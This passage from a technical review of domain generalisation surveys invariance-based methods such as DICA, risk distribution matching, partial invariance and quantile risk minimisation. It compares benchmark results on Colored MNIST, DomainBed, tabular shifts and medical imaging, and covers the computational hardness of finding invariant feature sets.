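| C | 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Hospitals A and B share the same rule but differ in their features and losses. A and C share the same features and losses but differ in their rules, and A and D share only their features. If two hospitals have the same features and the same rule, their joint distributions are identical, so their losses must match. If their rules differ, equal losses may not last when the features change. For example, if the share of positive tests rose to 80% in both A and C, the error rate would be 14% in A and 26% in C.

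Domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), an algorithm by Muandet and colleagues, learns a transformation of the inputs that makes the environments' feature distributions similar while keeping the information that the inputs carry about Y. It measures dissimilarity by the distributional variance, which is the average squared MMD between each environment and the average of all environments. Muandet and colleagues assume that the rule for Y given X is stable or varies smoothly with the distribution of X, so a spurious feature can meet both requirements. In Colored MNIST, for example, half the images are red in every environment, so colour by itself has zero distributional variance, but it is informative about the label.

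Matching features can also force a model to make errors. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 50% in another. If the model has to predict illness equally often in both, its error rates in the two hospitals must add up to at least 40%, even if a perfect predictor exists. Some methods avoid this by matching the features separately for each value of the outcome.

*Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues) applies the same distributional variance to losses. Its method, RDM, takes the distribution of losses over each environment's data points and adds the distributional variance across environments to the average training loss. A loss is a single number, so this avoids comparing distributions in many dimensions. To save computation, RDM in practice makes only one comparison, between the environment with the highest average loss and all the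 data combined.

Loss matching works poorly if the environments differ in noise. In the earlier example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor has mean squared errors of 10 and 20, so a penalty on unequal losses penalises the correct predictor. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that methods based on equal losses can recover causes only if the causal predictor's loss is the same in every environment. IRM does not need this condition, because it compares conditional means.

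Noise is not a problem in Colored MNIST, where shape is equally reliable in every environment. These are test accuracies from Eastwood and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues, for networks first trained with ERM:

| Method | What it matches | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 27.9% |
| CORAL | means and covariances of features | 65.6% |
| MMD | distributions of features | 66.4% |
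| IRM | rules | 69.7% |
| V-REx | average losses | 71.6% |
| RDM | distributions of losses | 72.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | nothing | 72.1% |

Feature matching did better than expected from the argument about colour. This is probably because the networks combine features, and shape and colour indicate the same label in 65% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other. The initial ERM training also mattered, since the five matching methods reached only 52% to 56% from a random start.

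### Other relaxations of strict invariance

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, argue that IRM constrains a predictor too much when a cause of Y has different effects in different environments. In their example,

Y = X₁ + cX₂ + noise,

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. A third variable, X₃, equals Y plus noise, and its relation to Y also varies between environments. IRM can use only X₁. If X₁, X₂ and the noise in Y all have variance 1, this gives a mean squared error of 2. Among the environments where c = 1, however, X₂ is invariant too, and using X₁ + X₂ reduces the error to 1.

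Partial invariance therefore requires the rule to be the same only within a chosen part of the environments. The analyst has to know which part the test environment resembles. If they choose wrongly and use X₁ + X₂ where c is −1, the error is 5, compared with 2 for IRM.

Their main result concerns a linear model with independent features, in which every environment draws its own coefficients at random. One feature always has the same coefficient. The analyst also wants to keep a second feature, whose coefficient has k possible values, while each other feature's coefficient has more than αk, for some α above 1. The result assumes that in at least one environment only the two wanted features affect Y, and that the analyst can identify the environments that differ from a reference environment in at most δ coefficients. Applying IRM to those environments then recovers the second feature with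 a probability that rises with α and falls with δ. With ten features, δ = 2, α = 10 and five selected environments, the probability is guaranteed to be at least 87%.

Without outside information, the cost of finding a suitable group of environments grows exponentially with their number. Choraria and colleagues rely on information such as dates. They predicted the prices of houses built from 1970 to 2010, using houses from earlier decades for training:

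| Method | Training period | Average error | Error in worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| Partial invariance | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Dropping the two oldest decades lowered the average error by 0.095 with the invariance penalty and by 0.044 without it. With the shorter training period, partial invariance and ERM had almost the same average error, but partial invariance did better in the worst decade. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that ERM would probably beat both IRM and partial invariance in their theoretical model, because all the model's features cause Y.

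Eastwood and colleagues relax the requirement differently, by asking for good performance in most environments. They assume that the training and test environments are drawn independently from one distribution of environments. They use quantile risk minimisation to choose the predictor with the lowest α-quantile of loss, the smallest value that the loss does not exceed in at least a share α of environments. This is the median loss across environments when α = 0.5 and the worst-case loss when α = 1.

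The method estimates the quantile by fitting a smooth curve to the training environments' losses. The curve extends beyond the highest observed loss, so a predictor with very unequal losses gets a high estimate. In Colored MNIST, the colour predictor's error rates are 20% and 10%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the curve is a normal distribution, the colour predictor's estimated 90% quantile is 24%, just below the shape predictor's constant 25%. Its estimated 95% quantile is 27%, so at that level the shape predictor has the lower estimate. Minimising the worst observed error would still select the colour predictor, whose worst error is 20%. As the quantile level α approaches 1, the spread of the losses dominates the estimate, and the method chooses the best predictor among those with equal losses.

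Two environments are far too few to estimate a 95% quantile, so here α only sets how cautious the method is. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the number of environments and the amount of data in each grow. They tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. With α = 0.9, it lowered the 90% quantile of loss across the test cameras from ERM's 2.73 to 1.81, and the average from 1.31 to 0.98. On a dataset of molecules with more than 43,000 test environments, α = 0.99 cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and left the average almost unchanged. The paper's quantiles for IRM and Group DRO on the molecules are identical to those for the photographs, evidently by mistake, so only the comparison with ERM is usable for the molecules.

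The three relaxations tolerate different failures:

| Approach | Requirement | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | the same rule within a chosen set of environments | environments outside the set |
| Quantile risk minimisation | low loss in a share α of environments | the worst 1 − α of environments |
| Distributional stability | a similar rule in every sub-population of mass at least α₀ | groups far smaller than α₀ |

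Suppose ten hospitals are equally likely to be drawn, but one of them treats 30% of all patients. With α = 0.9, quantile risk minimisation can ignore that hospital. Distributional stability with α₀ = 0.1 cannot, because the hospital's patients form a large enough sub-population. Nor can it ignore a group that makes up 15% of the patients in every hospital. That group is not an environment, so it affects the other two methods only through each hospital's average. However, environment labels have the important advantage of defining groups without reference to random noise in the outcomes, whereas a search over all sub-populations can select cases for their noise.

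### Which shifts reward invariance?

Discarding features can help only if the rule for Y given X changes. Under pure covariate shift that rule stays fixed, so dropping an informative feature makes the best possible predictions worse. But Muandet and colleagues point out that a model too simple to capture the rule may still be sensitive to changes in the inputs, so matching features may help with covariate shift too.

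Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found little benefit from any of these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built a testbed, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 neural networks with nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They used the same networks and tuning effort for every algorithm, and three ways of choosing the settings. No algorithm's average accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than one percentage point. With settings chosen on validation data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. Two years later, on five of the datasets, Eastwood and colleagues reported 63.3% for ERM, 64.1% for their own method and 64.6% for CORAL. They argue that such averages hide improvements in the worst environments, though these datasets have too few environments to measure those improvements.

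Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all the datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct for a given image. For example, a dog is labelled a dog whether it is drawn or photographed. On Colored MNIST, where the labelling rule does change, the result depended on which validation data they used to choose the settings. With data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, averaged over the three choices of test environment. With data from the training environments, they reached 51.8% and 52.0%. Colour predicts the label well in the training environments, so choosing settings there favours models that rely on colour. A method that can find an invariant predictor can therefore still fail because the available data doesn't identify the right settings.

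In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which shares its first author with the SRM work, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain why images and tables differ. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains most of what determines the label. A table often omits relevant variables, such as a patient's diet or the local economy, so the rule linking inputs to labels can change from place to place, as in the earlier recidivism example.

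To measure this, they separated each loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to Y|X-shift. The calculation reweights the source and target data to a shared distribution of inputs, concentrated where both have many cases. Any change in accuracy that remains at the same inputs must come from the rule. Some of their results for census and taxi data are:

| Prediction task and transfer | Fall in accuracy, in points | Share due to a changed rule |
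|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

They constructed the last transfer themselves because the natural shifts between places did not include a strong covariate shift. Among 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed rule (Y|X-shift) accounted for more than half the fall in 87% of cases. The paper's introduction gives this share as 80%, without explaining the difference. Many pairs share a source, so they are not independent evidence, but either figure shows that such shifts are common in these data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reached the same conclusion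 from 7,650 pairs in three census datasets.

Invariance helps only when the rule linking features to the outcome changes, and even then some useful features must keep a stable relation to the outcome. If a missing variable alters that relation for all of them, there is no invariant relation to find. In the tabular experiments, the ranking of 22 learning methods changed from one shift to another, and results for versions of DRO varied widely. More data helped more reliably. When Liu and colleagues added a variable on English proficiency to the income data, the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The 2024 study also notes that the source data may reveal little about the target, and tries to supply the missing context through a language model's representation of each row and of the place it came from.

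### When invariant features are too weak

Even when invariant features exist, they may leave out a lot of useful information. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) proves that using only stable features limits performance if the unstable ones carry additional information in every environment. The best predictor for any given environment then uses both. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, the shape predictor is right 75% of the time, but someone who knew that colour's correlation with the label had reversed could use colour to be right 90% of the time.

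Nobody can train that predictor before seeing the new environment, so the proof does not show that one fixed model can do better than the stable features everywhere. Diaz and colleagues also offer experimental evidence from marking organs and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans. Training only on features from an existing model whose output hardly changes between types of scanner did no better than training on the raw scans with heavy data augmentation (adding artificially altered copies of the images). Their method, MaskGen, supplies both the features and the raw scan but hides a random selection of them at each training step, so the model cannot rely on the raw scan alone. They report strong gains across changes of scanner type, hospital and disease.

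Choosing a more informative invariant set can also make invariance more useful. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who respond to a model's predictions by changing their own data. For example, an insurer might predict claims from a car's safety features and colour. Adding safety features changes the real risk, while choosing another colour changes only the prediction. A cautious insurer could use only the direct causes of claims, but some effects of the outcome may also be safe to use, provided nobody can manipulate them.

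The stable blanket is an invariant set that includes such effects. Suppose Y equals X₁ plus noise, X₂ equals Y plus noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. Predicting from the cause X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1, and adding X₂ reduces it to 0.5. If nothing can alter how X₂ depends on Y, the lower error is just as stable. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of objective people may have, the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes. Under further conditions, it also has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor, and they give counterexamples showing that this result can fail without those conditions.

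### The cost of finding invariant sets

With d variables there are 2^d possible sets, about a billion for d = 30. Checking one set is easy in a linear model, because the analyst only has to fit a regression in each environment and compare the coefficients. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether any set has nonzero coefficients that are equal across environments is NP-hard, even with only two environments. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with d unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

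Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle, choosing true or false for many variables so that a formula is true, into a search for an invariant set. The proof assumes that the analyst knows all variances and covariances exactly, so more data would not help. Zhou and colleagues' hardness result, by contrast, concerns learning from a limited sample. Both results are about the hardest cases, and practical problems may be easier. IRMv1 and SRM use gradient descent instead of searching over sets, but neither is guaranteed in general to find the invariant features.

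Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that also addresses the weakness of invariant features. They illustrate that weakness with photographs of cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another, strict invariance discards the background, although it would still help in any new environment where it matches more than half the time. Their estimator keeps such variables but makes them more expensive to use:

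minimise the average squared error + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|.

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j, and wⱼ reflects how much predictions using that variable can differ between environments. With γ = 0, this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ grows, the solution moves gradually towards the causal coefficients, provided the environments differ enough to identify them. A second setting limits the computation used for the weights. A low limit is enough if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, but the analyst does not know this structure in advance. Without it, the search can again take exponential time.
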